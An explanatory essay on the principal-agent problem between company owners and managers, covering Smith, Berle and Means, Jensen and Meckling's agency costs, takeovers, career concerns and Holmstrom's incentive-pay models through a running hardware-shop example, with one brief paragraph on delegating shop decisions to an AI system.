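# The principal-agent problem between managers and owners, and how it applies to AI companies and AI systems

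## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The principal-agent problem arises when one person acts on behalf of another and the two want somewhat different things. The principal is the person or group for whom someone carries out a task, and the agent is whoever carries it out, with some freedom to decide how. The best-known case is the large company, where salaried managers control shareholders' money. Since the eighteenth century, economists have suspected that people who run an organisation without bearing the results of their decisions run it worse than its owners would. The same suspicion now extends to the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, and to the systems themselves, since people have begun to delegate decisions to AI.

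### Smith's argument and his exceptions

Adam Smith gave the claim its classic form in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*. The book first appeared in 1776, but in the pages on companies Smith writes as if it were 1784, so they come from a later edition. He compared private partnerships with joint-stock companies, the ancestors of the modern corporation. In a partnership, each partner is liable for the firm's debts with his whole fortune and cannot transfer his place to a stranger without the others' consent. In a joint-stock company, each shareholder can sell his shares freely and can lose no more than he invested, a limit now called limited liability.

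That protection attracts people who would never risk joining a partnership, so joint-stock companies raise much more capital. It also leaves them with owners who seldom understand the business and who accept whatever dividend the directors think proper. (Smith's directors both oversaw the company and ran it day to day, whereas today the board of directors oversees a company and managers run it.) Because directors handle other people's money, Smith did not expect them to watch it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners watching their own. He compared them to a rich man's stewards, who think small matters are beneath their master's dignity and excuse themselves from attending to them. He concluded that negligence and waste must follow, more or less, in every such company.

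Smith did not think all directors were equally careless. In trading associations called "regulated companies", each member traded on their own account. Smith thought the directors of these companies were less fit than joint-stock directors to look after shared forts and garrisons, because a decline in the general trade could help them by reducing the number of their competitors, whereas a joint-stock director had a share in the common profit. Smith's reasoning implies that attention should rise with the amount a person has at risk, which is easier to test than a simple contrast between owners and everyone else.

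Smith also named four trades that a joint-stock company could carry on successfully without a monopoly, because the work can be reduced to routine: banking, insurance, canals, and the supply of water to a large city. Banking follows strict rules, and departing from them for some extraordinary gain is often fatal. Joint-stock companies stick to such rules more firmly than partnerships do. Insurers can estimate their risks roughly enough to work by method. A finished canal is simple to manage, and its owners can contract out the digging at so much a mile and so much a lock. Smith called foreign trade "a species of warfare of which the operations are continually changing", where success depends on constant attention to prices, rivals and the quality of goods. The four exceptions suggest that a manager's lack of interest does little harm where the work leaves little to his judgement.

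Having few owners could also help. The Hudson's Bay Company, a fur trader with modest capital and reportedly very few shareholders, was close to a partnership, and Smith thought it could be nearly as vigilant as one. But it faced no competitors in practice, so its success is weak evidence for the effect of vigilance alone.

How far any of this applies beyond the eighteenth century is disputable. *On Smith's Approach to Corporate Governance*, on the blog *Adam Smith's Lost Legacy*, warns against applying Smith's remarks to modern corporations. He was mainly criticizing chartered trading companies, some of which had staff in India, a round trip of more than a year by sea. His four exceptions operated in Britain, where their shareholders and creditors could watch them. This also complicates Smith's explanation. The trades that succeeded were both more routine and closer to home than those that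 failed, so his comparison cannot separate the effect of routine from the effect of distance.

His pessimism also fits poorly with later history. Ma and Shleifer (2025) point out in *The Invention of Corporate Governance* that investors who handed their money to corporate managers have usually got it back, often with a handsome return. Companies with hired managers plainly can work, but we still don't know how much their owners lose through the arrangement, or under what conditions.

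### How control passed to managers

By the 1930s large corporations dominated American industry. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means listed their largest shareholders and found that top managers often held trivial amounts of stock. Thousands of other shareholders held the rest. According to Ma and Shleifer, people who run major companies often own at most a percent or two of the stock, unless they are founders or heirs.

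An example shows why such holders leave managers alone. Suppose a company has 10,000 equal shareholders. One of them suspects waste, spends $1,000 looking into it, and raises the value of the company by $1 million. Her part of the gain is $100, so she loses $900, while the other 9,999 shareholders each gain $100 for doing nothing. Her vote is also unlikely to change who sits on the board. Managers therefore gain control without the owners ever deciding to give it up. Berle and Means observed that the typical small shareholder either fails to return the voting form or signs it over to the management.

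Berle and Means worried less about idle managers than about managers who take the company's assets for themselves. Ma and Shleifer explain why this difference matters for the remedy. A manager who spends a dollar of company money on a needless project might gain a few cents' worth of prestige, so even a modest shareholding would give him reason to hesitate. If he takes the dollar for himself, he gains all of it, and only very strong and expensive incentives can outweigh that. Berle and Means therefore looked to the law for a solution. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, whose 1976 model of a manager who owns part of the company reshaped the field, looked to incentives and markets instead.

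Later research found that founders and their families quite often kept substantial stakes even in the largest American companies, and that companies with scattered owners were the exception in most other countries with stock markets. Ma and Shleifer report that the usual danger in those countries is a controlling shareholder who enriches himself at the expense of the smaller ones. A large stake therefore doesn't guarantee that its holder will treat the other shareholders well.

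### The terms, in one shop

Suppose Ruth owns a hardware shop and hires Daniel to manage it for a fixed salary of $50,000 a year. Ruth is the principal and Daniel is the agent. Ruth is entitled to whatever remains after the shop has paid its suppliers, rent, wages and taxes. That might be $60,000 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. Her right to this remainder is called the residual claim, which in a company normally belongs to the shareholders.

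Daniel's stake is the part of the shop's gains and losses that falls on him. It can come from shares, pay, legal liability, reputation or the risk of dismissal. Even a manager on a fixed salary usually has some stake, because he needs another job if the shop closes. But on a fixed salary, he gains little from extra effort. An evening spent checking the stockroom might save the shop $200, all of which goes to Ruth, while Daniel loses the evening. If Ruth paid him a tenth of the profit, the same evening would bring him $20. Whether he would then stay late depends on how much he values his evening.

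A private benefit is a gain that a manager gets from a decision and does not share with the owners, such as the evening at home. Ma and Shleifer sort the conduct that worries shareholders into four kinds, all of which can occur in a shop. Daniel can put in too little effort, buy a smarter van than deliveries require, or open an unprofitable second branch because he likes being in charge of two. He can also order paint at inflated prices from a firm he secretly owns, which is self-dealing and the most direct of the four.

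Hidden action, also called moral hazard, is conduct that the principal cannot observe and so cannot reward or punish directly. Ruth sees that takings fell by a tenth in March, but she cannot tell from the accounts whether Daniel closed early most afternoons or roadworks kept customers away.

### When different interests do damage

Ruth and Daniel want different things in every version of the story, but the shop suffers in only some of them. If Ruth works at the next counter and can dismiss Daniel at a week's notice, his wish to leave early does her little harm. She loses control if she moves abroad and sees only the yearly accounts. She also loses it if she watches him lock up at three every day but has signed a five-year contract she cannot break, or needs the consent of eight brothers and sisters to dismiss him. Divergent interests harm the principal when she lacks either the information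 to detect bad conduct or the power to act on it. If Ruth has the power but not the information, she may also dismiss an honest manager for poor results caused by the roadworks.

Smith described a case in which the ability to inspect and the power to correct belonged to different overseers. Parliament gave the company of merchants trading to Africa about £13,000 a year to maintain British forts on the coast, and a committee of nine merchants spent it. The committee accounted for the money to an Exchequer official who had no training in what a fort should cost. Naval officers could inspect the forts and report to the Admiralty, but the Admiralty had no authority to correct the committee. The government could remove members, but they served three years at most and earned very little, so the threat of removal was too weak to deter misconduct. Critics accused the committee of sending bricks and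 stones so bad that builders had to tear down the repaired walls and rebuild them from the foundations. Smith reported this only as an accusation, but his account still shows how an organisation with several overseers can have almost no effective oversight.

### Three relations to keep apart

To test whether managers without a stake do worse, we have to specify for whom. When a manager works for an owner, the owner bears the loss. If Daniel, the manager, slacks off, Ruth, the owner, earns less.

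External harm is loss that falls on people who are neither owners nor managers, and that the company does not pay for. Suppose the shop sells paraffin heaters, and checking each one for leaks costs $5. If a faulty heater burns down a customer's house and the customer cannot prove where the fault lay, Ruth pays nothing. If she has incorporated the shop, limited liability caps her loss even when the customer wins in court. Loyalty to the owner can make such harm more likely. A share of the profit gives Daniel a reason to check the stockroom, but also a reason to skip the heater checks. Smith had noticed that owners may care little about outsiders. He wrote that no other sovereigns could be "so perfectly indifferent" to the happiness or misery of their subjects as the East India Company's shareholders.

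Delegating to an AI system resembles hiring a manager for the shop in some ways. If Ruth let an AI system order the stock and set the prices, she might be no better able to see what it does, or to correct it in time, than she was with Daniel. But the system draws no salary, owns no shares and does not have to look for another job if the shop fails. Neither the economics of managers nor the common label "AI agent" establishes whether anything in the system corresponds to Daniel's wish for a free evening. In computing, an AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, regardless of whose interests it serves.

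### What would count for and against the claim

The claim has a narrow version, that a person does the same job worse with a smaller stake, and a broad version, that organisations do worse under hired managers than they would under their owners. John Stuart Mill accepted something like the narrow version but doubted the broad one. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he argued that a large enterprise can pay enough to attract managers whose intelligence more than makes up for their "inferior interest in the result". He added that companies commonly gave their managers a percentage of the profits, which also brings the managers' interests closer to the owners'.

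Goshen and Squire's *Principal Costs* (2017) argues that owners who exercise control also make mistakes and have conflicts of interest. Ruth may know nothing about hardware and order the wrong stock in good faith. If she has co-owners, she may push the shop into a deal that benefits her and loses them money. Daniel, too, may misjudge demand in good faith, or he may overpay his own paint firm. Shifting control from one side to the other reduces one side's costs and raises the other's, the paper argues, at a rate that differs from company to company. This explains why even a sole owner who doesn't need outside capital may sensibly hire a manager. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (2024) gives an example of the costs of owners' control in listed companies, where activist shareholders demand that a firm borrow money to buy back its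 own shares.

From this, Goshen and Squire predict that properly controlled studies will find no general link between a company's value and the rules that strengthen or weaken its shareholders, and they think most existing studies support this prediction. Failing to find a link supports their theory only weakly, because noisy data would give the same result. But if studies large enough to detect a link kept failing to find one, that would count against the broad version of the claim.

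The main rival explanation for bad management is incompetence. If a manager ruins a company because he is not up to the job, a larger stake would only make him lose more money along with the shareholders. Incompetent managers should make mistakes in all directions, including mistakes that hurt themselves, whereas badly motivated ones should err towards their own comfort, prestige or profit, and mostly where nobody is looking. If Daniel keeps the shop window spotless but neglects the stockroom, Ruth has reason to suspect his motives. If he neglects both and also forgets to claim his own expenses, he is probably incompetent.

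In practice, poor motivation is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability or knowledge. A company that offers its managers a larger stake may attract abler people, which would improve its results even if nobody worked harder. Poor motivation can also cause ignorance. Smith's shareholders, for example, did not understand the business partly because they had so little reason to learn about it. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where a sitting manager's stake changes for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. If that manager's decisions improve as the stake grows, especially in matters the owners cannot see, that supports the narrow claim. If the decisions stay the same, or if people with nothing to gain run comparable organisations just as well, then bad management mainly has other causes.

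## Theory: how a manager with a small stake decides

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) set out the standard model for the claim that a person does the same job worse with a smaller stake. It compares a manager who owns all of a company with the same manager after she has sold part of it to outsiders. Her salary, tastes and abilities stay the same and only her share of the gains and losses changes, so incompetence cannot explain any decline in her decisions.

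### One decision at three sizes of stake

Suppose a project costs the company C more than it will ever bring in, but gives the manager a private benefit worth B to her. It might be a grand headquarters, or a contract for a friend's firm. If she owns a fraction a of the company, her own part of the loss is a × C, and she takes the project whenever

B > a × C

If C is $1 million, a sole owner (a = 100%) bears all of it and builds the headquarters only if it is worth more than $1 million to her. With 10% of the shares, she bears $100,000 and builds it if it is worth more than that to her. At 0.325%, the effective ownership share that Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated in 1990 for chief executives of large American companies, the threshold falls to $3,250. A manager who would get $150,000 worth of pleasure from the headquarters would not build it as sole owner, but would build it with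 either of the smaller stakes. She and the other shareholders together would then be $850,000 worse off.

A sole owner also buys comforts. Jensen and Meckling mention thick carpets, supplies bought from friends, and a bigger computer than the work requires. A sole owner pays the full price, so she keeps spending until the last dollar gives her a dollar's worth of enjoyment, whereas a manager with 95% of the shares continues until it gives her 95 cents' worth. Because a sole owner usually spends something on comforts, waste in the model is only the spending beyond what she would choose.

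Jensen and Meckling thought lost effort probably mattered more than perks. Finding a profitable new line of business is tiring, and a manager may have to learn an unfamiliar technology to run it. Suppose a venture would add $1 million to the company's value but involve evening work and worry that the manager would pay $50,000 to avoid. She would pursue it if she owned 10% of the shares, because she would gain $100,000, but not if she owned 0.325%, because she would gain only $3,250. The lost value would not appear in the accounts, because the company never had the money.

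A small stake in a large company can still be worth a lot of money. At a $10 billion company, a 0.325% stake is worth $32.5 million, and a merger that destroyed a tenth of the company's value would cost the manager $3.25 million. Her share of an unneeded $1 million aircraft would be only $3,250, which she would hardly notice. The model predicts that managers of very large companies will be careless about perks and more careful about large losses, unless running a bigger company is worth more to them than their share of the loss.

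### Who pays for the waste

A less familiar part of the paper concerns who ends up poorer. Suppose Ruth's hardware shop has grown into a chain worth $10 million, which she owns outright and now runs herself. She sells 90% of it and stays on as manager. She would like the $1 million headquarters, which is worth $150,000 to her. With only 10% of the shares, she will build it.

If the buyers expect her to behave as she did when she owned the whole chain, they pay $9 million. The headquarters then reduces the chain's value to $9 million, so their 90% is worth $8.1 million and they lose $900,000. Buyers who expect the headquarters offer only $8.1 million. Ruth then has $8.1 million in cash and shares worth $900,000, a total of $9 million, so she bears the entire cost of the headquarters.

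The same holds whatever fraction she sells. If V is the value buyers expect the company to have once she owns only a fraction a of it, they pay (1 − a)V for the rest and she keeps shares worth aV. Her total is (1 − a)V + aV = V, so every dollar of expected waste reduces her wealth by a dollar.

Ruth cannot solve this by promising to forgo the headquarters. The buyers have no reason to believe her, because once she has their money, the headquarters costs her $100,000 and is worth $150,000 to her. She does better by giving them the power to stop her. Suppose audits and a spending limit would rule out the headquarters, at a total cost to the chain of $50,000. The chain is then worth $9.95 million, which is also Ruth's wealth after the sale. Without supervision, she would have $9 million and a headquarters that she values at $150,000. Supervision therefore leaves her $800,000 better off, and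 she would accept it at any cost below $850,000.

Jensen and Meckling call the full cost of such a relationship agency cost, and divide it into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent, through audits, budgets and pay schemes. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guarantees. For example, Ruth might hire an outside auditor herself, or give up the right to sign large contracts alone, even though the chain will then sometimes miss a good deal. The residual loss is the value still lost because her decisions differ from those that would be best for the shareholders. If the audits cost $50,000, the limit on contracts costs $30,000 in missed deals, and Ruth still overspends by $100,000 on company cars, the agency cost is $180,000. Gindis (2020), in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling’s definition*, considers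 counting the agent's own costs an improvement on earlier work.

On this view, the "negligence and profusion" Smith described do not show that joint-stock companies are a mistake. Ruth sells only because she has a better use for the money, perhaps a business too large for her to finance alone, and she has good reason to keep the agency cost low because she pays it. Jensen and Meckling thought it a fallacy to call a company inefficient just because it does worse than one whose managers obey perfectly at no cost; a critic has to show that some workable arrangement would do better.

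Their result depends on buyers who judge the seller correctly on average, and it describes a single sale. Ruth bore the discount on the shares when she sold them, so a chief executive who joins the chain forty years later has no similar reason to invite an audit. The price also reflects only what shareholders expect to lose. If Ruth saves money by skipping the heater checks and never has to pay for the fires, buyers will pay more for her shares. The sale therefore gives her no reason to accept supervision on the customers' behalf.

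### Spare cash and debt

Ruth could also keep all the shares and borrow what she needs. Jensen and Meckling explain that large companies are rarely financed this way because nobody will lend $100 million to a founder who has put in $10,000, since she could gamble with it at the lenders' expense. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) argued that debt could nevertheless restrain the managers of companies with more cash than good investments to spend it on.

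Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after funding every project expected to earn more than its capital costs. Shareholders would do best if the company paid this cash out to them to invest elsewhere. But managers have reasons to keep it. A larger company gives them more power, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Growth also creates senior posts for subordinates to be promoted into. And a company that funds projects with its own cash doesn't have to justify them to investors.

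Suppose a company has $100 million of free cash flow a year, and its managers put it into projects that earn 5% when shareholders could earn 10% elsewhere at the same risk. Each year's investment then produces $5 million a year forever. Discounted at 10%, that income is worth only $50 million, so shareholders lose half the value of what was invested.

Managers who promise to pay the cash out as dividends can cut the dividends later. Jensen's remedy is for the company to borrow a large sum and use it to buy back shares. If it borrows $800 million at 10%, interest takes $80 million a year and leaves the managers $20 million to misspend. If they miss the payments, the lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court. The buyback also raises the stake of any manager who doesn't sell. A manager with $2 million of stock in a company with $100 million of shares owns 2%. If the company buys back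 $80 million of the other shares at the same price, she owns 10%.

Jensen's main evidence came from American oil companies. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had combined cash flows of $48.5 billion. Demand was falling and the industry had too much capacity, yet the companies kept exploring. Estimates of the value of what they found from 1982 to 1984 ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil acquired a retailer and Exxon a maker of office equipment.

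Managers may have misjudged the market. Jensen blamed the failed acquisitions partly on bad luck and partly on a lack of expertise outside oil. But he also cites research on 1975 to 1981 which found that share prices tended to fall when oil companies announced more spending on exploration, and to rise when industrial companies announced more investment. Investors apparently recognised the overspending at the time, so it is less likely that the whole market made the same honest mistake. The mistakes also tended to favour growth, as Jensen's theory predicts.

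Debt does little to curb waste in a fast-growing company that has profitable projects and no spare cash, because the company must already keep raising money from investors, who examine its plans each time. Too much debt also brings a risk of bankruptcy that can outweigh the savings from reduced waste. Jensen's problem of managers wasting spare cash still applies to a large part of the economy. According to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025), companies mature enough to distribute cash dominate the stock market by both value and earnings.

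### What can take the place of a stake

Shares are only one way in which a bad decision can cost the person who makes it. If K stands for everything else she expects to lose by the project, she takes it only when

B > a × C + K

If a manager owns no shares, her job is worth $2 million to her, and building the headquarters adds 5 percentage points to her chance of dismissal, then her expected loss, K, is $100,000. That deters her as much as owning 10% of the company would. Whether hired managers need large stakes therefore depends on how big K is and whether it rises with the harm they do.

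A takeover is one source of K. *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (Manne 2009, a reprint of a 1965 article) argued that control of a company is a valuable asset in its own right, and that many mergers happen because somebody wants to buy that control. Suppose a company would be worth $1 billion under good managers but sells for $600 million under its present ones. A bidder can buy the company for $800 million, replace the managers, and make $200 million before expenses. Small shareholders who could never organise a revolt only have to accept the offer. Managers who foresee this have a reason to keep the share price high.

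This works only if the share price closely follows the quality of management, which Manne called a fundamental premise. Bidders must also be able to profit from what they discover. An article on the economics website Econlib argues that American law makes this harder by requiring anyone who buys 5% of a listed company to disclose it. Other investors then bid up the price, so the person who did the research has bought only 5% of the shares before the price rises.

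Because bids are expensive, the threat of takeover also leaves room for considerable waste. Jensen reports that in the early 1980s, buyers who took companies off the stock market paid on average over 50% more than the previous share price. If every bidder had to pay 50% extra, managers could waste up to a third of a company's potential value before anyone could profit by removing them. The premium for a typical company may be lower, since these were companies that somebody particularly wanted. A hostile bid, which managers oppose, can't succeed if a founder or family with most of the votes refuses to sell. Managers with spare cash can also make wasteful takeovers themselves.

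Researchers disagree about how much discipline takeovers provide. Jensen put the shareholders' gains from three oil mergers at over $17 billion, and noted that the threat of a bid alone led Phillips and Unocal to cut their spending and return money to shareholders. But *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the research on mergers, concludes that the market for hostile takeovers produces "no meaningful benefits at all". Jensen's figures come from one shrinking industry with unusual amounts of cash, so they are weak evidence about other companies. But a review of completed mergers can easily miss deterrence, because managers who serve shareholders for fear of a takeover may never receive a bid.

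### Concern for a career

A manager without shares still wants a good salary next year. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the labour market can therefore discipline managers, because employers base future pay on past results. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modelled this idea and found that a manager's concern for her career can harm a company as well as help it.

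In the model, each year's result is the sum of the manager's ability, her effort and luck. Employers see only the result, infer her ability from it, and pay her accordingly. She therefore has a reason to work hard to look more able than she is. Employers expect this and allow for it, so on average they don't overestimate her. But she still has to work hard, because they would mistake low effort for low ability.

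The effect can be much larger than that of a small shareholding. If improving results by $1 million raises her salary by $20,000 a year for the next ten years, she gains $200,000, compared with $3,250 from a 0.325% shareholding. But the incentive weakens as employers get to know her. Suppose her ability never changes, and employers are at first as unsure of it as they are of each year's luck. They should then give her first year's result half the weight in their estimate of her ability, and her tenth year's result only an eleventh. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in Holmstrom's mathematics and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same.

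Career concerns work best on young managers whose results appear quickly. A chief executive a year from retirement has almost no future salary to protect, and a manager doesn't suffer much if the damage she caused comes to light after she has moved on. Owners can also threaten to dismiss a manager, but Jensen and Meckling expected that threat to be weak when she has specialised knowledge of the company, her performance is hard to judge, or a successor is hard to find.

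Holmstrom's deeper objection is that the manager cares about her reputation, which may be only weakly related to the company's finances. She may turn down a risky project with excellent prospects because employers would blame her if it failed. She may also prefer a project that shows results this year to a better one that takes ten years. Owning more shares would reduce both temptations, and caring more about her career would strengthen them.

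### Competition

Jensen and Meckling argued that owners still need to supervise managers when their company has competitors. Many economists have believed otherwise, reasoning that a wasteful company has higher costs and eventually fails. But if every hardware chain wastes 5% of its costs, prices will settle at a level that covers the waste, and no chain will go bankrupt because of it. Jensen and Meckling added that the owner of a monopoly has the same reason to watch her managers as any other owner, because she wants her money just as much.

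Their argument shows that competition cannot remove agency cost entirely, but it assumes that all the rivals are equally wasteful. If one person can afford to own and run a whole hardware shop, she can undercut the chains until they reform or close. Hardly anyone can buy an oil company with their own savings, so owner-managers provide little competition in that industry.

In 1986, Jensen gave competition more credit for pushing managers towards efficiency, but thought this pressure was weaker in new activities and in those that earn far more than they need to keep going. Companies with more cash to waste therefore tend to face less pressure from rivals. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025) describes the same danger in companies whose assets bring in so much cash that managers can waste it with little risk of failure.

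Competitors also help owners judge their managers, even when bankruptcy isn't a threat. If the shop across the street lost as much trade in March as Ruth's did, she can suspect the roadworks rather than Daniel. But competition rewards low costs however a company achieves them, and a rival that skips its heater checks can undercut one that pays for them.

### Pride and duty

So far the manager has cared only about her own gains and losses. Around 1990 the management scholars Lex Donaldson and James Davis developed an alternative called stewardship theory. They argued that many managers want to do their work well, take responsibility, and see the organisation succeed, and so look after it much as an owner would. If such a manager would give up $200,000 to avoid the shame of wasting a million dollars, K is $200,000 even when nobody is watching.

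Agency theorists would give the board a chairman who is independent of the chief executive. Donaldson and Davis, arguing from stewardship theory, saw advantages in letting one person hold both posts, because a steward needs authority more than supervision. Constant checking may even discourage a steward. But an owner can seldom tell in advance whether a manager is a steward or only pretending to be one, and trusting the wrong person can be ruinous.

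A real steward can also harm shareholders if her loyalty is to the company's survival rather than to them. The head of a declining oil company who keeps exploring because he believes in the firm and its workers loses as much money as one who keeps exploring because he enjoys running an empire. Jensen later argued that managers need a vision or strategy to work towards, and that the company's value is only the scorecard. Stulz considers this an extension of Jensen's earlier ideas, though some commentators took it as a renunciation of them.

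Unlike the other forces, pride and duty can protect people outside the company. Jensen and Meckling count charitable gifts among the benefits that managers take at shareholders' expense, so their model treats a manager's conscience much like a taste for any other perk. Suppose proper heater checks would cost Ruth's chain $1 million a year and prevent fires for which it would never have to pay. Ruth would give up as much as $50,000 a year to protect her customers, but she owns the whole chain and would bear the full $1 million, so she skips the checks. A hired manager who cares exactly as much and owns 0.325% would bear only $3,250 of the cost, so he orders them. If the shareholders raised his stake to 10%, he would take better care of their money, but he would also stop the checks because his share of the cost would rise to $100,000.

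## Theory: why tying pay to results can fail

If managers who own little of the company neglect the owners' interests, the owners can try incentive pay, which rises and falls with a measure of results such as profit or the share price. Incentive pay can fail because results depend partly on luck and no measure captures everything a manager does. Even if it made managers perfectly loyal to the owners, it could leave everyone else worse off.

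### Paying for effort that nobody sees

Ruth sees only her shop's profit, which depends on both Daniel's effort and luck, such as the roadworks outside. If Daniel paid her a fixed rent and kept all the profit, he would have every reason to work, because he would keep every dollar he added. But he would also bear every loss the roadworks caused, and since he dislikes risk, he would accept only if Ruth lowered the rent to make up for it. As Holmstrom points out in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the owner ultimately pays for the risk she puts on the manager.

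In a few special cases Ruth could avoid this cost. If Daniel didn't mind risk, he could rent the shop. If luck played no part, she could pay him a fixed wage for reaching the profit that proper effort produces, and nothing for falling short. A similar scheme would work if luck had firm limits. Suppose a year of proper effort always produces a profit between $50,000 and $70,000. A profit of $49,000 then proves that Daniel slacked, and Ruth can threaten a penalty so severe that he never risks slacking. Usually, however, bad luck can produce the same results as laziness, so the results are only imperfect evidence of Daniel's effort.

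The informativeness principle, from Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), holds that an owner should tie a manager's pay to a signal if, and only if, the signal adds information about the manager's effort to what the existing measures already reveal. One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If an inspection can show that the part that failed was outside his control, the best contract pays him more than if a part he was responsible for had failed after the same time.

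The principle can justify basing people's pay on things they don't control. Daniel has no influence over sales at the shop across the street, but they help Ruth allow for the roadworks. Tying his pay to a coin toss would only add risk, because she would learn nothing from the result. The same reasoning applies to burglary insurance. Suppose good locks affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes. A break-in is then evidence of carelessness, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence, so the policyholder should bear a fixed amount of any loss and the insurer should cover the rest.

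Pay should change more when a result is stronger evidence of effort. Suppose a certain profit is three times as likely when Daniel works hard as when he slacks. Ruth should pay him a bonus for that profit, and a larger one if it were ten times as likely. She should penalize him for a result that is more likely when he slacks. In this model, Ruth learns nothing about Daniel's effort from the result, because she already knows he will work hard under the contract she has offered. But he does so only because she will pay him as if she were judging his effort from the result.

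Holmstrom showed that even a very noisy signal has some value, provided Ruth can collect it and write it into the contract for free. But an informative signal may be useless if the contract has to take a simple form. Economists still consider the informativeness principle the most robust result in this field, according to *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018). Several economists have used it to judge chief executives' pay by looking for informative signals that the contracts leave out.

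Critics of executive pay have used the principle to argue that chief executives shouldn't profit from a booming economy. Holmstrom agrees in many cases, but he wouldn't remove the whole effect of oil prices from the pay of oil executives. They have to decide how much to invest based on those prices, and they might decide badly if the prices didn't affect their pay.

### The best share of the results

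The principle helps identify the right measures, but not how steeply pay should rise with them. A common model gives the manager a fixed salary plus a constant share of output, which is simple and hard to game. If Ruth offers Daniel $1,000 for selling $40,000 of goods in a month, and he has sold only $25,000 by the 29th, he has a reason to delay the next big sale until the new month. Under a constant share, he earns the same from a sale whenever he makes it. In 1987 Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom proved that, under certain assumptions, a constant share is the best possible contract for a manager who can watch results build up and adjust his effort as he goes.

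Let e stand for Daniel's effort, measured by the profit it adds on average. Output is e plus luck, where luck averages zero and has variance v. Ruth pays him s + b × output. His effort costs him c × e²/2, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last. The number r measures how much he dislikes risk. The variance of his pay is b²v, and in this model he dislikes that risk as much as a certain loss of rb²v/2. The contract is therefore worth this much to him:

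s + be − ce²/2 − rb²v/2

An extra unit of effort earns him b and costs him ce, so he works until the two are equal:

e = b/c

Ruth expects to keep (1 − b)e − s. If we add her part to Daniel's, s disappears, because it only moves money from one to the other. Ruth can set s so that Daniel is just willing to take the job, and keep everything above that for herself. She therefore wants the b that makes their total as large as possible. With e = b/c, the total is

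b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²v/2

It is largest where a small change in b makes no difference, which is where 1/c − b/c − rbv = 0. Solving for b gives

b = 1/(1 + rcv)

Suppose money is in units of $10,000, r = 2 and c = 1. In a steady trade, with v = 0.5, luck typically moves profit by about $7,000 and the best share is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In a more erratic trade, with v = 2, luck typically moves profit by about $14,000 and the best share is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Daniel's effort adds $5,000 to profit in the first case and $2,000 in the second. If he owned the shop, it would add $10,000 in either case.

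Ruth could get more effort in the erratic trade by keeping Daniel's share at 0.5. His effort would add $5,000, but the arrangement would cost him $1,250 in fatigue and $5,000 in risk. Together they would be $1,250 worse off than if she had paid a flat salary and he had made no effort.

The formula suggests an innocent explanation for the tiny stakes of many chief executives. Suppose events outside a manager's control typically move the value of a $10 billion company by $3 billion a year. If she owned 10% of the shares, her wealth would move by $300 million, and she would want a great deal of extra pay to accept that risk. If she owned 0.325%, it would move by just under $10 million. On this view, the owners lose some of her effort when her stake is small, but they could lose more by paying her to accept the risk of a large one. The formula also predicts smaller stakes where results are noisier,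 which economists can test by comparing companies.

### Measured and unmeasured work

So far, Daniel has had only one task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is the dispute over paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, so they preferred a fixed wage.

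The same thing could happen in the shop. The till records what Daniel sells, but not whether he gives customers sound advice, keeps the stockroom in order or checks the heaters properly. Suppose he is content to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and doesn't care how he divides them, so he divides them as Ruth asks. If she adds a 5% commission on sales, selling earns him extra money and is no more tiring than his other work, so he moves all his hours to it. He may even work 45 hours, but the shop will still do worse if it can't survive without the work he has dropped.

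Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a builder who renovates a house. Homeowners seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays can disrupt their lives and such a clause would be easy to write. They also want courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail, which they can't measure. If the job is worthless without these, a fixed price is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Clauses about timely completion are more common in commercial construction. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is because the work is more standardized, so buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

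This problem is separate from the one about luck. In the earlier formula, an accurate measure justified strong incentives. When Daniel has several tasks, Ruth may do best to leave even a perfectly accurate measure of one task out of his pay, because rewarding that task means he gives up more pay when he spends time on the others. She can encourage a task by paying for it or by paying less for tasks that compete for his time.

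The result depends on Daniel doing some useful work on a flat salary. In the earlier formula he did none, and if that were the case, Ruth might have to accept uneven effort across his tasks. The result also depends on his tasks competing for his time. If practice in basic skills made it easier for a teacher to teach reasoning as well, rewarding test scores would be a better idea.

Ruth can also split the job, paying one person commission to sell and another a salary to check the heaters, so that neither has to choose between the two tasks. Or she can restrict what Daniel does, for example by forbidding him to run his own business during shop hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect such restrictions to be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. Firms may therefore have good reason to keep most of their staff on fixed pay and impose rules that look merely bureaucratic.

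Fast-food chains show how ownership differs from a commission. At the time of the 1991 paper, companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the kitchen to save money this year reduces the value of his own business. A hired manager on a 90% commission would have the same reason to sell but much less reason to maintain the kitchen, because incentive pay depends only on what the contract measures, while an owner also bears gains and losses that take years to appear.

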